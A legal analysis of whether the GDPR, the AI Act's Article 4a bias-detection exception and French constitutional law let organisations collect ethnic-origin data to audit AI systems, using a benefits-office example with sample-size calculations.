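The prohibition does not apply if a person explicitly consents to the use of the data for a specified purpose. National law can remove this option. Consent must be informed and freely given, and a pre-ticked box does not count as consent.

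Job applicants are the standard example of people whose consent may not be free, because they may fear that refusing to answer will cost them the job. The European Data Protection Board, in which national data protection authorities cooperate, therefore considers consent from current or future employees unlikely to be free. It allows for exceptional cases in which refusing would have no adverse consequences at all. Under the GDPR's preamble, organisations should also not rely on consent where there is a clear imbalance of power, for example when the organisation is a public authority. The benefits office would therefore struggle to rely on consent too.

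Ringelheim, writing about the rules before the GDPR, thought the danger was smaller when an employer collects ethnic data to promote equality. Such an employer has little reason to coerce anyone, and workers have no obvious reason to fear that it will use their answers against them. She pointed to Belgian law, which accepted workers' consent as a justification for processing sensitive data only if the purpose was to give them an advantage. The argument has some force, but it concerns the employer's motives, which applicants cannot see. Since they can see who receives the form, an employer would have a better case if a separate body collected the answers and the recruiters never learned who had replied.

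The employer could also ask rejected applicants about their racial or ethnic origin after filling the job. This might make consent valid, as van Bekkum grants in his doctoral thesis, *Where Law meets Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reprints the English version of his 2023 article with Zuiderveen Borgesius. But the employer may find the question awkward, and if too many people refuse to answer, the sample will not be representative.

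Selective refusal can badly distort an audit. In the example of the 10,000 benefits claimants, the minority claimants whom the system flagged might distrust the office, so that only 30% of them consent, compared with 60% of everyone else. The auditor then has 108 minority claimants who were flagged and 984 who were not, a rate of 9.9%. The rate for the other claimants stays at 8%. The measured gap is about two points instead of ten, although everyone in the sample answered truthfully.

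Consent is more plausible where people do not depend on the organisation. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case*, published in 2024, discusses a dating app that suspected its matching algorithm of disadvantaging users with a non-Dutch background or darker skin. Users of such an app lose little by refusing to state their ethnicity. But the paper warns that self-reported ethnicity cannot fully solve the problem unless those who answer are representative of all users.

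### Legal claims, legislation and research

Article 9(2)(f) allows processing that is necessary to establish, exercise or defend a legal claim. Ringelheim argued that the corresponding exception in the old directive could allow a claimant to collect ethnic data to establish a presumption of discrimination, and the respondent to use statistics to rebut it.

The exception is much less useful before a dispute arises. Van Bekkum cites a leading commentary on the GDPR, according to which an organisation can rely on the exception only if a claim exists or is imminent. A firm therefore cannot use it to test its hiring software before anyone complains, although that is the best time to find a fault.

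Article 9(2)(b) covers obligations and rights in employment and social security law, so it could apply to both the employer and the benefits office, provided that EU or national law, or a collective agreement under national law, authorises the processing. A law that required employers to monitor the ethnic composition of their workforce could provide that authority. The general duty not to discriminate is a much weaker basis, because it contains nothing about collecting such data.

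Article 9(2)(g) allows an organisation to process the data for reasons of substantial public interest, and fighting racial discrimination very probably qualifies. Here too, however, a firm cannot rely on the exception unless EU or national law provides a basis for the processing, and that law must be proportionate and include specific safeguards.

The exception for scientific research and statistics, Article 9(2)(j), also needs a basis in law, and the work must comply with Article 89. That article requires safeguards so that researchers use no more data than necessary. They should use data that identify nobody if those would suffice, and otherwise pseudonymise the data where the work allows it. According to the GDPR's preamble, statistical results must not support decisions about particular individuals. An auditor could report that the benefits system wrongly flags too many minority claimants,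 but using the same ethnic data to reopen individual cases would require another justification.

This exception is more widely available than the others because several states have general research laws. Dutch law, for instance, allows researchers to process special categories of data if the work serves a public interest, obtaining explicit consent is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, and safeguards protect people's privacy. A university team testing the benefits system might well meet these conditions, but a company privately checking its own product would find it harder to show that it was doing research in the public interest.

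### The separate basis in Article 6, and police data

An Article 9 exception lifts only that article's prohibition. All processing of personal data also needs a legal ground under Article 6. The Court of Justice confirmed in 2023, in a case about health data (C-667/21), that both articles apply together. For a private firm, van Bekkum considers "legitimate interests" the most plausible ground. The firm must show that the audit is necessary and that the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh its own. Public authorities cannot use that ground for their official tasks, so the benefits office would normally have to rely on a legal obligation or a public task laid down in law.

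The GDPR's general rules also apply. The auditor must inform people about the processing, keep the data secure, and delete or anonymise them when they are no longer needed. The rule against reusing data for incompatible purposes is less of an obstacle, because the GDPR generally treats statistics and research as compatible with the original purpose if the required safeguards are in place. The office may therefore be able to reuse its record of whom it flagged, but it still needs a separate exception to use the column on origin.

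Police forces and prosecutors follow a separate law, Directive 2016/680, when they process data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. Article 10 allows them to process data revealing ethnic origin only where this is strictly necessary and appropriate safeguards exist. EU or national law must also authorise the processing, unless it protects someone's vital interests or the person has manifestly made the data public. Article 10 does not list consent as a ground for processing. Article 11 prohibits profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of such data. A force that wanted to add ethnic origin to its records to test a crime prediction system would therefore usually need a law permitting it. If it gave the records to a university for research, the GDPR would generally govern the university's use of them.

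### Does the GDPR block audits?

Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius argue that the GDPR prevents most organisations from using ethnic data to test their AI systems. Their argument, written before the AI Act existed, has five steps:

1. An organisation cannot properly test a system for ethnic discrimination without knowing the ethnicity of the people it affects, because proxies can hide the problem.
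2. Article 9 prohibits the organisation from asking for that information or inferring it.
3. The list of exceptions is exhaustive, and courts should interpret each one narrowly.
4. Consent is often invalid, the exception for legal claims requires a concrete dispute, and the other relevant exceptions require legislation.
5. Neither the EU nor any member state had adopted legislation for this purpose.

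Van Bekkum mentions several legal scholars who disagree and suggest that data protection law is not an obstacle to equality data, including one who sees a need to "myth bust" the contrary view. He and Zuiderveen Borgesius reply that they found no detailed argument for the scholars' position in the literature.

In 2009, Ringelheim concluded that the earlier Data Protection Directive's rules on sensitive data were no obstacle where the data were necessary to carry out antidiscrimination policies. But most of her argument concerns what states may authorise, including by requiring employers to carry out monitoring. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius agree that states may authorise such uses. The disagreement is over what an organisation may do when its legislature has not acted, and the answer depends mainly on how strictly one judges consent.

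A different objection to the first step of the argument is that somebody needs ethnic data to test the system, but not necessarily the organisation that runs it. In the Dutch student grant case, the national statistics office supplied the data on origin that revealed the disparity. The fifth step is somewhat too broad if it includes research, since the Dutch research exception can cover a study of discrimination without mentioning AI. Van Bekkum himself notes that Finland requires public authorities, employers and education providers to assess how far they achieve equality, although he does not know whether the legislators had AI audits in mind.

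The argument is therefore strongest for the case its authors chose, a firm that wants to test its hiring software on all its applicants before anyone has complained. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* also expects that the exceptions will rarely be available in recruitment. The argument is weaker for independent researchers, or for services whose users can freely refuse. Article 4a of the AI Act has since changed the fifth step by providing an EU basis for processing special categories of data to detect and correct bias in AI systems.

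*On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations*, a 2024 paper, notes that Article 9 does not rank high among the legal reasons for GDPR fines, and suggests that its exceptions may partly explain this. Another possible reason is that cautious organisations never collect the data. In that case, the low number of fines would be a poor measure of how many audits the rule has prevented.

### Laws that permit equality monitoring

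Legislatures can allow organisations to process data on racial or ethnic origin to check whether people of different origins enjoy equal opportunities or treatment. Britain did so in its Data Protection Act 1998, passed while it was an EU member. The Data Protection Act 2018 continues this rule and extends it to data on religion, health and sexual orientation. The processing must be necessary for identifying or reviewing equality between groups in order to promote or maintain it, but it does not require consent.

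The British rule bars an organisation from using the data for decisions about a particular person, or from processing them if this is likely to cause someone substantial damage or distress. The organisation must also stop using a person's data within a reasonable time if that person objects in writing. An employer could ask applicants about their origin on a separate form and compare the answers with its software's rankings, but could not use the form to raise or lower an individual applicant's score.

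Dutch law has long had a narrower exception. According to Ringelheim, the data protection act of 2000 allowed organisations to process data on origin to reduce existing inequalities by giving members of a minority preferential treatment. They could use only the country of birth of the person, their parents or their grandparents, or other criteria set by law, and anyone could object in writing. The Dutch act implementing the GDPR contains much the same rule. An employer can use it for a positive action programme, but not merely to find out whether its software discriminates.

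As far as van Bekkum knows, the United Kingdom was the only EU member state ever to adopt an exception allowing the use of special categories of data to fight discrimination. His article also lists six jurisdictions outside the EU with comparable rules: Bahrain, Curaçao, Ghana, Jersey, Sint Maarten and South Africa. In 2020, the Dutch government announced that it intended to allow the use of such data in certain cases to prevent discrimination by algorithms. While the EU was drafting the GDPR, the FRA had suggested stating explicitly that organisations could collect such data to combat discrimination, but the legislators did not take up the suggestion.

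### The proposal to amend Article 9

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR on 19 November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. The proposal is separate from the AI Act amendments that produced Article 4a. It would add an exception, Article 9(2)(k), for processing special categories of data to develop and operate AI systems. The Commission designed this exception for sensitive data that end up in training material unintentionally, so it is not the one auditors have been asking for.

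Developers would have to take measures to avoid collecting special categories of data. If they still found such data, they would have to remove them or, if that took disproportionate effort, prevent the system from using them in its output or disclosing them. But a fairness audit requires someone to collect accurate data on origin deliberately and keep them long enough to compare the groups. So even if the exception became law in this form, it would not give the benefits office the data on origin that it lacks.

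Two other parts of the package could matter more to auditors. The Commission wanted to change the definition of personal data, which could have taken some pseudonymised files outside the GDPR. It also proposed the GDPR's first definition of scientific research (Wyber, 2026, *What Counts as Scientific Research?*). A broad definition could help a company present an audit as research, though the company would still need a basis in EU or national law.

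The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They kept the existing definition of personal data but added rules on pseudonymisation (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. The privacy group noyb objected that the changes would create "massive loopholes for AI" (noyb, *AI*, 2026).

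Rudl expects the European Parliament to adopt its own position in February 2027. The Parliament and the member states can begin negotiating only after that, so Article 9 remains unchanged for now.

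## The exception for detecting and correcting bias in AI systems

Article 9 of the GDPR remains unchanged, but Article 4a of the AI Act now lets organisations that develop or use AI systems process data on racial or ethnic origin without people's consent. The processing must be strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and the organisations must meet six conditions. This gives the benefits office the legislation that the GDPR's public interest exception requires. The office still has no data on its claimants' origin, and some of the conditions make such data harder to collect or share.

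### How the rule changed between 2021 and 2026

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act already contained an exception, quoted by van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, that allowed the use of special categories of data to monitor, detect and correct bias, with "appropriate" safeguards. According to *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), only providers of high-risk systems could use it, which excluded an employer using hiring software that someone else had built. In a presentation, van Bekkum (2023) asked who would decide what was appropriate. The European Parliament's compromise text of May 2023 was more specific. Providers would normally have to use anonymised data or synthetic data, meaning artificial records that imitate real ones. Otherwise they would have to pseudonymise the sensitive data, keep them from third parties and document why they needed them.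 Similar conditions became part of Article 10(5) of the Act in 2024.

Along with the exception, Article 10 imposes a duty on providers of high-risk systems. Under Article 10(2)(f), they must examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Article 10(2)(g) requires them to take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. *It's complicated* (2025) notes that the Act does not clearly define the methods, and treats Article 10(5) as a right that providers gained along with their new burdens. Van Bekkum (2024) interprets Article 10(5) as allowing providers to collect sensitive data to fulfil the duty, which matters because many of them have no such data to reuse.

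Article 10(5) was due to apply from 2 August 2026, along with most of the rules for high-risk systems. It never did, because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force six days earlier, deleting Article 10(5) and inserting Article 4a.

The change began with the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published on 19 November 2025. To make it easier to comply with data protection law, the Commission proposed opening the exception to providers and deployers of all AI systems and models. It also proposed dropping the word "strictly" from "strictly necessary". It prepared no impact assessment for the amendments, which it described as technical.

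| | Article 10(5), 2024 | Commission proposal, 2025 | Article 4a, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use the exception | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers and deployers of all AI systems and models | Providers and deployers of all AI systems and models |
| Standard | Strictly necessary | Necessary; for the newly added organisations, "necessary and proportionate" | Strictly necessary |
| Who must look for bias | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers of high-risk systems; unclear for the others | Providers of high-risk systems |

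The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, responded on 20 January 2026 in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026*. They supported the extension in principle. Systems outside the high-risk list can also harm people, and an undetected bias may affect far more people than testing for it does. But they asked the legislators to restore the strict necessity requirement for everyone, to limit the exception outside high-risk systems to cases in which the risk from bias was "sufficiently serious", and to give examples in the preamble. They also objected to the wording that the first paragraph "may apply" to the newly added organisations, because it left unclear whether those organisations would have to test for bias or would only be allowed to.

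By 12 February, the phrase "strictly necessary" was back in the preamble of a compromise text, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The final regulation includes the phrase in both paragraphs of Article 4a. It also limits the newly added organisations to the kinds of bias listed in Article 10(2)(f), and its preamble gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits or licences. A bias that is likely to have a negative impact on fundamental rights is enough, because the legislators did not adopt the "sufficiently serious" test.

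### Who can rely on Article 4a, and from when

If a software company sold the benefits office a system trained on old case files, the company is the provider and the office is the deployer. The AI Act classes as high-risk the systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It is debatable whether this covers a system that only selects people for investigation. The answer affects the company's duties, but the office can rely on Article 4a either way.

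Recital 9 of the amending regulation links Article 4a to the GDPR. It describes detecting and correcting bias as a substantial public interest and presents the conditions of Article 4a as a way of complying with GDPR Article 9(2)(g). It makes the same link to the law on police data, so a police force that uses an AI system to predict crime may now have the legal authority to test that system by ethnic origin. Policing is outside the Racial Equality Directive, but Article 4a also covers biases that harm fundamental rights in general.

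The other GDPR rules still apply, including the requirement for a legal ground under Article 6. Once its duty to look for bias applies, the software company could argue that the testing fulfils a legal obligation. The office has no such obligation under Article 4a, so it would have to show that the audit is part of a public task laid down in law. Recital 9 calls Article 4a a "legal basis", but it is unclear whether the article can also establish that task.

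Article 4a mentions only providers and deployers, so a university, equality body or campaign group that wants to examine somebody else's system needs a different exception, such as the one for research.

The article also applies only to AI. The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer how to produce its outputs, and its preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. If an official had drawn up the office's list of districts by hand, the office probably could not use Article 4a to test it, even though the list would produce the same gap of 18% against 8%. *Sensitive data, AI discrimination and the GDPR*, a set of training slides for lawyers (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025), treats the Dutch student grant agency's selection by age, education and distance as an AI system. That classification is doubtful if officials set the risk points themselves.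 An office with a crude scoring sheet would then have less freedom to check for discrimination than one with a machine-learning model.

The exception's starting date is slightly unclear. Article 4a is in the AI Act's opening chapter, which already applied when the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026. But according to recital 9, the legal basis should apply from the date on which "that Regulation", apparently the AI Act itself, enters into application, and the Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026. Both dates have passed, so organisations can use the exception now.

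The legislators postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems, including the duty to look for bias, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that form part of regulated products. According to Recital 9, Article 4a applies earlier so that providers can prepare. If the office's system counts as high-risk, was already in use before December 2027 and does not change significantly in design, the company and the office have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

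### The six conditions, starting with other data

An organisation may process data on ethnic origin under Article 4a only if it meets all of these conditions:

- (a) It cannot detect and correct the bias effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data.
- (b) Technical limits restrict re-use of the data, and the organisation protects them with state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
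- (c) Only authorised people with confidentiality obligations have access, under strict and documented controls.
- (d) No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- (e) The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- (f) Its records explain why it strictly needed the data and why other data would not do.

Condition (a) can rule out an audit that uses personal data. If the office's system scored claimants only by district, a table of how many minority claimants live in each district would be enough to calculate the rate at which it flags them. If a statistics office could supply that table without identifying anybody, the benefits office would not need data on individuals. The table would not be enough for a system that combines dozens of details about each claimant, because such a system may give two neighbours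 very different scores.

Synthetic data are unlikely to help the office. Software generates them by reproducing patterns in real records, so if those records contain no information on origin, the synthetic data cannot show how origin is linked to the other details. *My Kind of Woman* (2024), a paper on gender stereotypes in AI, takes the same condition in the earlier Article 10(5) to mean that organisations should first use synthetic or anonymised data. But the condition does not expressly require a failed attempt, and a trial would seem pointless if the office can explain why synthetic data could not work.

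An anonymous questionnaire is a more serious alternative, and might be enough to detect the gap. Correcting it is harder, because the office would want to run several revised versions of the system on the same claimants and compare the results by origin, which requires linking each answer to the details the system uses. The office could therefore argue that anonymous data are enough for detection but not for correction. The IAPP's *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR*, an analysis for privacy professionals, describes preferring anonymous data where feasible as sensible, because they make it harder to target individuals.

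### How many people the office may ask

If the office does need personal data, strict necessity should also limit how much it collects. Suppose it wants to be able to detect a gap as large as 18% against 8%. It tests at the 5% significance level, so that if there is no real gap, it has a 5% risk of reporting one. It also wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size if it exists. For two groups of equal size, a standard formula gives the number of people needed in each:

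n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.13 × 0.87) + 0.84 × √(0.18 × 0.82 + 0.08 × 0.92))² ÷ 0.10² ≈ 176

In this formula, 0.13 is the average of the two rates and 0.10 is the gap between them. The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for a 5% significance level and 80% power.

Two groups of 176 make 352 people, or 3.5% of the office's 10,000 claimants. But the office cannot select 176 minority claimants in advance, because it does not know who they are. Only about a fifth of a random sample would belong to the minority, so the office would need about 500 answers, 100 from minority claimants and 400 from others, to get about the same statistical power.

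The numbers rise quickly for smaller gaps:

| Rates to distinguish | People per group, if the groups are equal | Answers from a random sample, one fifth minority |
|---|---|---|
| 18% and 8% | 176 | 500 |
| 13% and 8% | 590 | 1,740 |
| 11% and 8% | 1,500 | 4,500 |

Asking all 10,000 claimants to find a ten-point gap would be hard to defend as strictly necessary. But if the office revises its system and wants to know whether a three-point gap remains, it might need answers from almost half of its claimants. Article 4a does not specify a sample size, and EU law sets no minimum disparity from which to calculate one. The office has to decide which gap would be too small to matter and record its reasons before it knows the result.

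These figures count completed answers, and Article 4a does not require claimants to reply. In the earlier example of selective refusal, the measured gap shrank from ten points to two because flagged minority claimants answered half as often as everyone else. Writing to more people would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

Weighting the answers would not solve this either. The office knows whom it flagged, so it could see that 49% of flagged claimants had replied, compared with 60% of the rest, and give the replies from flagged claimants more weight. The estimated rates would then be 11.8% for the minority and 9.6% for the others, still a gap of only about two points. Weighting fails because the missing replies come disproportionately from flagged minority claimants, and the office cannot tell which non-respondents belong to the minority.

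A small sample with reminders and interviews would therefore probably be better than a large mailing with few replies. It would also involve a smaller amount of sensitive data. Claimants might speak more freely to an outside survey firm than to the office that investigates them, but condition (d) could prevent the office from hiring such a firm.

### Storing, sharing and deleting the answers

To meet conditions (b) and (c), the office could store the answers under codes, apart from the case files, and let only two or three analysts use them. The system would log each time an analyst opened the data. Fraud investigators must have no access, because using a claimant's origin to decide whom to visit is a misuse that the conditions are meant to prevent. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* examines a similar case in recruitment and concludes that correcting ethnic bias with such data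 can be lawful if the organisation meets all the conditions, but that also using the data for other purposes would breach both the AI Act and the GDPR.

The company built the system and can change it, but has no contact with claimants. The office can ask claimants about their origin, but condition (d) apparently prevents it from passing the answers to the company. *Fairness versus privacy*, an article from Erasmus University Rotterdam, describes the availability of accurate sensitive data as a continuing challenge, and Article 4a does little to solve it. The office could run tests written by the company and send back tables that identify nobody. Alternatively, the company could pay volunteers for their data, although they might differ from the people who claim benefits.

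Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with the software and compliance teams of an Italian bank to examine hiring tools that use another company's language model to read CVs and score applicants. The provider of such a tool is responsible for its compliance, but may lack the technical information about the model needed to demonstrate it. The provider can test the scores with its own sample, but may be unable to examine the model's training data.

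Outside auditors may not be allowed to see people's answers about their origin. Article 4a bars access by "other parties" but does not define the term. The GDPR distinguishes third parties from processors, which are contractors that handle data on an organisation's behalf and under its instructions, so one could argue that an auditor working as the office's processor is not another party. On a more literal reading, the term covers anyone outside the office. The auditor could then inspect the office's calculations and totals, but could not check whether the office had left out inconvenient cases or recorded people's origin wrongly. This limit weakens the audit most when there is reason to distrust the office.

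Equality bodies' access to bias tests is also unclear. The July amendment requires them to request AI Act documentation through the market surveillance authority, which can obtain it from the provider or deployer. That documentation would include the results of a bias test if the provider had recorded them, but condition (d) may prevent equality bodies from obtaining the underlying data on racial or ethnic origin.

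Condition (e) requires the office to delete the answers once it has "corrected" the bias, but the article does not define when bias counts as corrected. If the office removes the districts and the gap falls from ten points to three, it might consider the bias corrected, while an auditor might disagree. If it finds no bias to correct, it must delete the answers when the retention period ends. In either case it can keep tables that identify nobody. But if the company retrains the system a year later, the office cannot test the new version on the old answers. It has to ask claimants again, and people who answered the first time may refuse. The condition limits the damage from a leak or a change of government, but makes it harder to monitor the system over time.

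Condition (f) concerns the organisation's written reasons, so no part of the tests corresponds directly to it. The office could explain that the system uses too many inputs for district totals to reveal the gap, that the office has no data from which to generate synthetic records, and that it needs linked answers to compare revised versions of the system. It should also record how it chose the sample size. The data protection authority can ask to see these records, but Article 4a does not require the office to publish them.

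### Permission without a duty to test

The second paragraph of Article 4a states that it creates no obligation to detect or correct bias. The benefits office may therefore collect the answers or do nothing. From December 2027, the software company will have to examine its data for bias if the system is high-risk and no transitional rule applies. But Article 10(2) does not specifically require the company to collect data on ethnic origin, and the company may claim that it has met its duty without doing so.

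An organisation that can choose whether to test for bias has several reasons not to. Collecting the data costs money, and a mistake can lead to a fine. The amended Article 10(1) also requires datasets for high-risk systems to meet the conditions of Article 4a(1), according to the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the amendments, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A provider that breaks those conditions could therefore infringe the AI Act as well as the GDPR. Anyone who sued the office could also use the gap of 18% against 8% in its own records as evidence.

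Organisations also have a reason to test their systems. Before July 2026, an organisation accused of discrimination could argue that data protection law had prevented it from checking its system, but that argument is now weaker. If a claimant has established a presumption of discrimination, an organisation that could have tested its system and chose not to will find it harder to prove that the system was necessary. However, this incentive depends on people bringing cases, and few have done so.

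*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that organisations will use the exception too freely. Discussing the proposed AI Act, it warns that leaving providers to interpret such requirements could lead them to apply the rules inconsistently, at the expense of data protection. Careless firms could collect too much data under the same uncertainty that leads cautious firms to collect none. In their joint opinion, the EDPB and EDPS stressed that data protection authorities would be primarily responsible for supervising this processing. These authorities will presumably have to decide case by case what strict necessity means in practice.

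### Where national law is stricter

Article 4a is part of an EU regulation, so it applies directly in all member states and takes precedence over conflicting national law. A basis in EU law is enough for the GDPR's public interest exception, and recital 9 presents Article 4a as such a basis. On this view, an organisation that meets the six conditions needs no further permission from its national parliament. GDPR Article 9(4) gives this view some support, because it lets member states add conditions for processing genetic, biometric and health data but does not mention data on ethnic origin. If states could forbid what Article 4a permits, a company selling the same hiring software in several countries could test it for ethnic bias in some of them but not in others.

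Other arguments favour leaving stricter national rules in place. Under Article 4a, organisations "may exceptionally process" the data. This lifts an EU prohibition, but it is less clear that it also entitles them to process the data when a state forbids it for its own reasons. The article applies in addition to the GDPR, which allows states to adopt more specific rules for processing by public authorities. A public office also has only the powers that the law gives it, and Article 4a does not expressly empower it to ask claimants about their ancestry. A state whose constitution restricts ethnic data could also argue that the EU treaties require respect for national constitutional identity.

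A private firm seems to have a stronger case for relying on Article 4a than the benefits office, because it does not need a statutory power to conduct a survey and a national ban would directly defeat the purpose of the EU rule. The limits on the benefits office's powers could be decisive even if everyone accepts that EU law takes precedence. The Court of Justice has not ruled on either situation. In January 2026, the EDPB and the Commission were preparing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act interact, but guidelines cannot settle a conflict with a national constitution. Such a conflict is most likely in France, where the Constitutional Council has restricted the processing of data on ethnic origin.

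## France: a constitutional limit on ethnic data

France restricts data on racial or ethnic origin through its data protection act, its penal code and its constitution. A person's consent satisfies the act and the penal code but not the constitution, which France's Constitutional Council interpreted in 2007 as ruling out studies based on ethnic origin or race. An auditor in France who meets every condition of Article 4a may therefore still face a constitutional objection. But the Council accepted studies that use birthplace or nationality, and French statisticians have used these data to publish a good deal about discrimination.

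### The 1978 act and the penalty for breaking it

France passed its data protection act in 1978, three years before Convention 108. The original Article 31 prohibited anyone from keeping computer records that revealed a named person's racial origin without that person's express agreement. According to the Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2014-412 QPC du 19 septembre 2014* (2014), a 2004 reform that implemented the EU's 1995 directive added ethnic origin to the list of sensitive data. The rule is now in Article 6 of the act, which refers to the exceptions in GDPR Article 9.

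The act refers to people's "alleged" racial origin to avoid suggesting that human races exist. *Race judicata* (Möschel, 2009) attributes a similar caveat in recital 6 of the Racial Equality Directive to the French negotiators.

In November 2020, an official from the CNIL, the French data protection authority, explained the exceptions to members of parliament (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 47*, 2020). Social scientists may collect data on origin if people consent or have manifestly made the information public. Public research bodies, but not private researchers, may also collect it without consent if the work is in the public interest and the CNIL has published an opinion on it. The national statistics office, INSEE, and the ministries' statistical departments have their own exception, which requires an opinion from the national council for statistical information. The government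 can also authorise processing by decree for important reasons of public interest, but the official knew of no such decree involving ethnic data.

The deputy preparing the inquiry's report remarked that these rules seemed relatively flexible, whereas earlier witnesses had given the impression that researchers could do little beyond one large national survey.

Article 226-19 of the Penal Code sets a penalty of up to five years in prison and a fine of €300,000 for storing, without express consent, data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, "except in the cases provided for by law". According to the Conseil constitutionnel's commentary, there is no offence if the person consents. The Conseil upheld this provision in 2014, in a case about records of blood donors.

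The commentary equates the "cases provided for by law" with the exceptions in the 1978 act. Since the act now refers to the GDPR's exceptions, a company that meets the conditions of Article 4a has a good argument that it commits no offence. But the argument is new, and a cautious compliance officer may not want to be the first to rely on it in a criminal court.

### What the Constitutional Council decided in 2007

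The constitutional limit came from a failed attempt to make research easier. In September 2007, *Amendement n° 55* (Mariani, Tabarot and Huyghe, 2007) proposed a new exception for studies of discrimination, integration and the diversity of people's origins. The CNIL had recommended such a change that May. Researchers would have needed authorisation from the CNIL instead of consent from the people they studied. The amendment became Article 63 of a bill on immigration and asylum.

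Members of parliament referred the bill to the Constitutional Council, which struck down Article 63 on procedural grounds on 15 November 2007 (decision 2007-557 DC). An amendment had to have some connection with the bill, and the Council found none between a rule on research data and a bill on immigration.

That was enough to strike down the article. The Council added that studies of this kind may use "objective data" but cannot be based on ethnic origin or race without infringing Article 1 of the constitution, which guarantees equality before the law "without distinction of origin, race or religion".

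The result did not surprise Möschel. In 1991 the Council had refused to let a statute refer to "the people of Corsica", because the constitution recognises only the French people. In 1999 it had rejected parts of a European charter that promoted the use of regional and minority languages in public life. He was more critical of the reasoning, because the Council did not say which principle in Article 1 it meant. He also thought it would become much harder to measure discrimination against France's visible minorities.

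The meaning of "objective" was particularly unclear. A 2008 commentary in the Council's own journal gave names, geographic origin and previous nationality as examples of objective data, but added that studies could also use subjective data, such as a person's "feeling of belonging". The Council's secretary-general usually writes these commentaries, which carry weight but are not binding. If studies can use a feeling of belonging, data on ethnic origin cannot be unconstitutional merely because they are subjective. Möschel concluded that the distinction depended on the Council's own assumptions about what was objectionable.

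The CNIL has since applied a more workable test, which is whether a study sorts people according to an "ethno-racial reference system", meaning a fixed set of ethnic or racial categories. A researcher may ask people which origin they feel they have when they think about their family history, but may not give them a list of ethnic groups to choose from.

The limits differ in how they respond to the usual safeguards:

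| Rule | What it restricts | With express consent | With anonymous data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 act, Article 6 | Processing personal data that reveal origin | Processing is lawful, if other data protection rules are met | Does not apply |
| Penal Code, Article 226-19 | Storing such data | No offence | Does not apply |
| Decision of 2007 | Studies based on ethnic origin or race | Still applies | Still applies, according to the CNIL |

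The 2007 statement may not bind anyone. Under the Council's case law, only the outcome of a decision and the reasons necessary to support it are binding, and the Council did not need this statement to strike down Article 63. In practice the argument has made little difference. The CNIL treats the statement as law for companies as well as public bodies, and Parliament knows how the Council would probably rule on a new attempt.

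### Trajectories and Origins, and the new census question

France's main source on discrimination by origin is *Trajectoires et origines* (Trajectories and Origins), a survey by INSEE and the national demographic institute, INED. According to Stéphane Jugnot's history of the debate, INED planned in 2007 to record people's skin colour. The final questionnaire instead asked where respondents and their parents were born and what nationality they had at birth. It also covered language, religion, schooling, work and housing. People who reported discrimination could give skin colour as the reason, so the survey could record how others had treated them without assigning them to a racial group.

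The first edition, in 2008–2009, interviewed about 22,000 people in mainland France. The second, in 2019–2020, interviewed about 27,000 and also asked about grandparents. It found that roughly a third of people under 60 were immigrants or had at least one immigrant parent or grandparent. The share of people aged 18 to 49 who reported unequal treatment or discrimination in the previous five years rose from 14% in the first edition to 18% in the second. Most of the increase came from women reporting sexism.

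These are self-reported experiences, and people may have become more willing to describe them as discrimination. People also cannot notice unfairness in a score they never see. The sample is large for a survey but far too small to test a particular office. It covers about one in 1,300 people of the relevant age, so if a benefits office has 10,000 claimants, only about eight would probably have taken part.

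In 2025, INSEE added a question on parents' birthplace to the census, which covers about nine million people a year. This should eventually provide figures for much smaller areas than the Trajectories and Origins survey can. The human rights group Ligue des droits de l'Homme and several trade unions urged people not to answer. The question is easier to defend under the 2007 decision than some of that survey's questions, because birthplace is one of the clearest examples of objective data. But the objectors worried about how a government might use the answers, which the distinction between objective and subjective data does not address.

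In February 2020, the CNIL applied its test to another INED survey, on social and demographic change in France's overseas departments and regions. Some questions, such as those on experiences of discrimination, produced subjective data. The CNIL accepted the project because the survey was not intended to classify people, even indirectly, by their declared ethnic or supposed racial origin.

### What an employer may ask

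The CNIL's *Recommandation relative au traitement des données à caractère personnel* (2025), adopted on 10 April 2025, explains how companies and public employers can survey the diversity of their staff. It gives examples of questions on either side of the constitutional line:

| Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|
| Where were you born? (mainland France, overseas France, elsewhere in Europe, outside Europe) | Which of these ethnic groups do you belong to? (Asian, Latin American, Arab, Scandinavian) |
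| What was your nationality at birth? | What is your racial origin? |
| How do you think others see you? (for example, as coming from mainland France, the African continent or the Asian continent) | Which race do you belong to? |
| Do you think you belong to a group that is treated unequally in France because of origin or skin colour? | |

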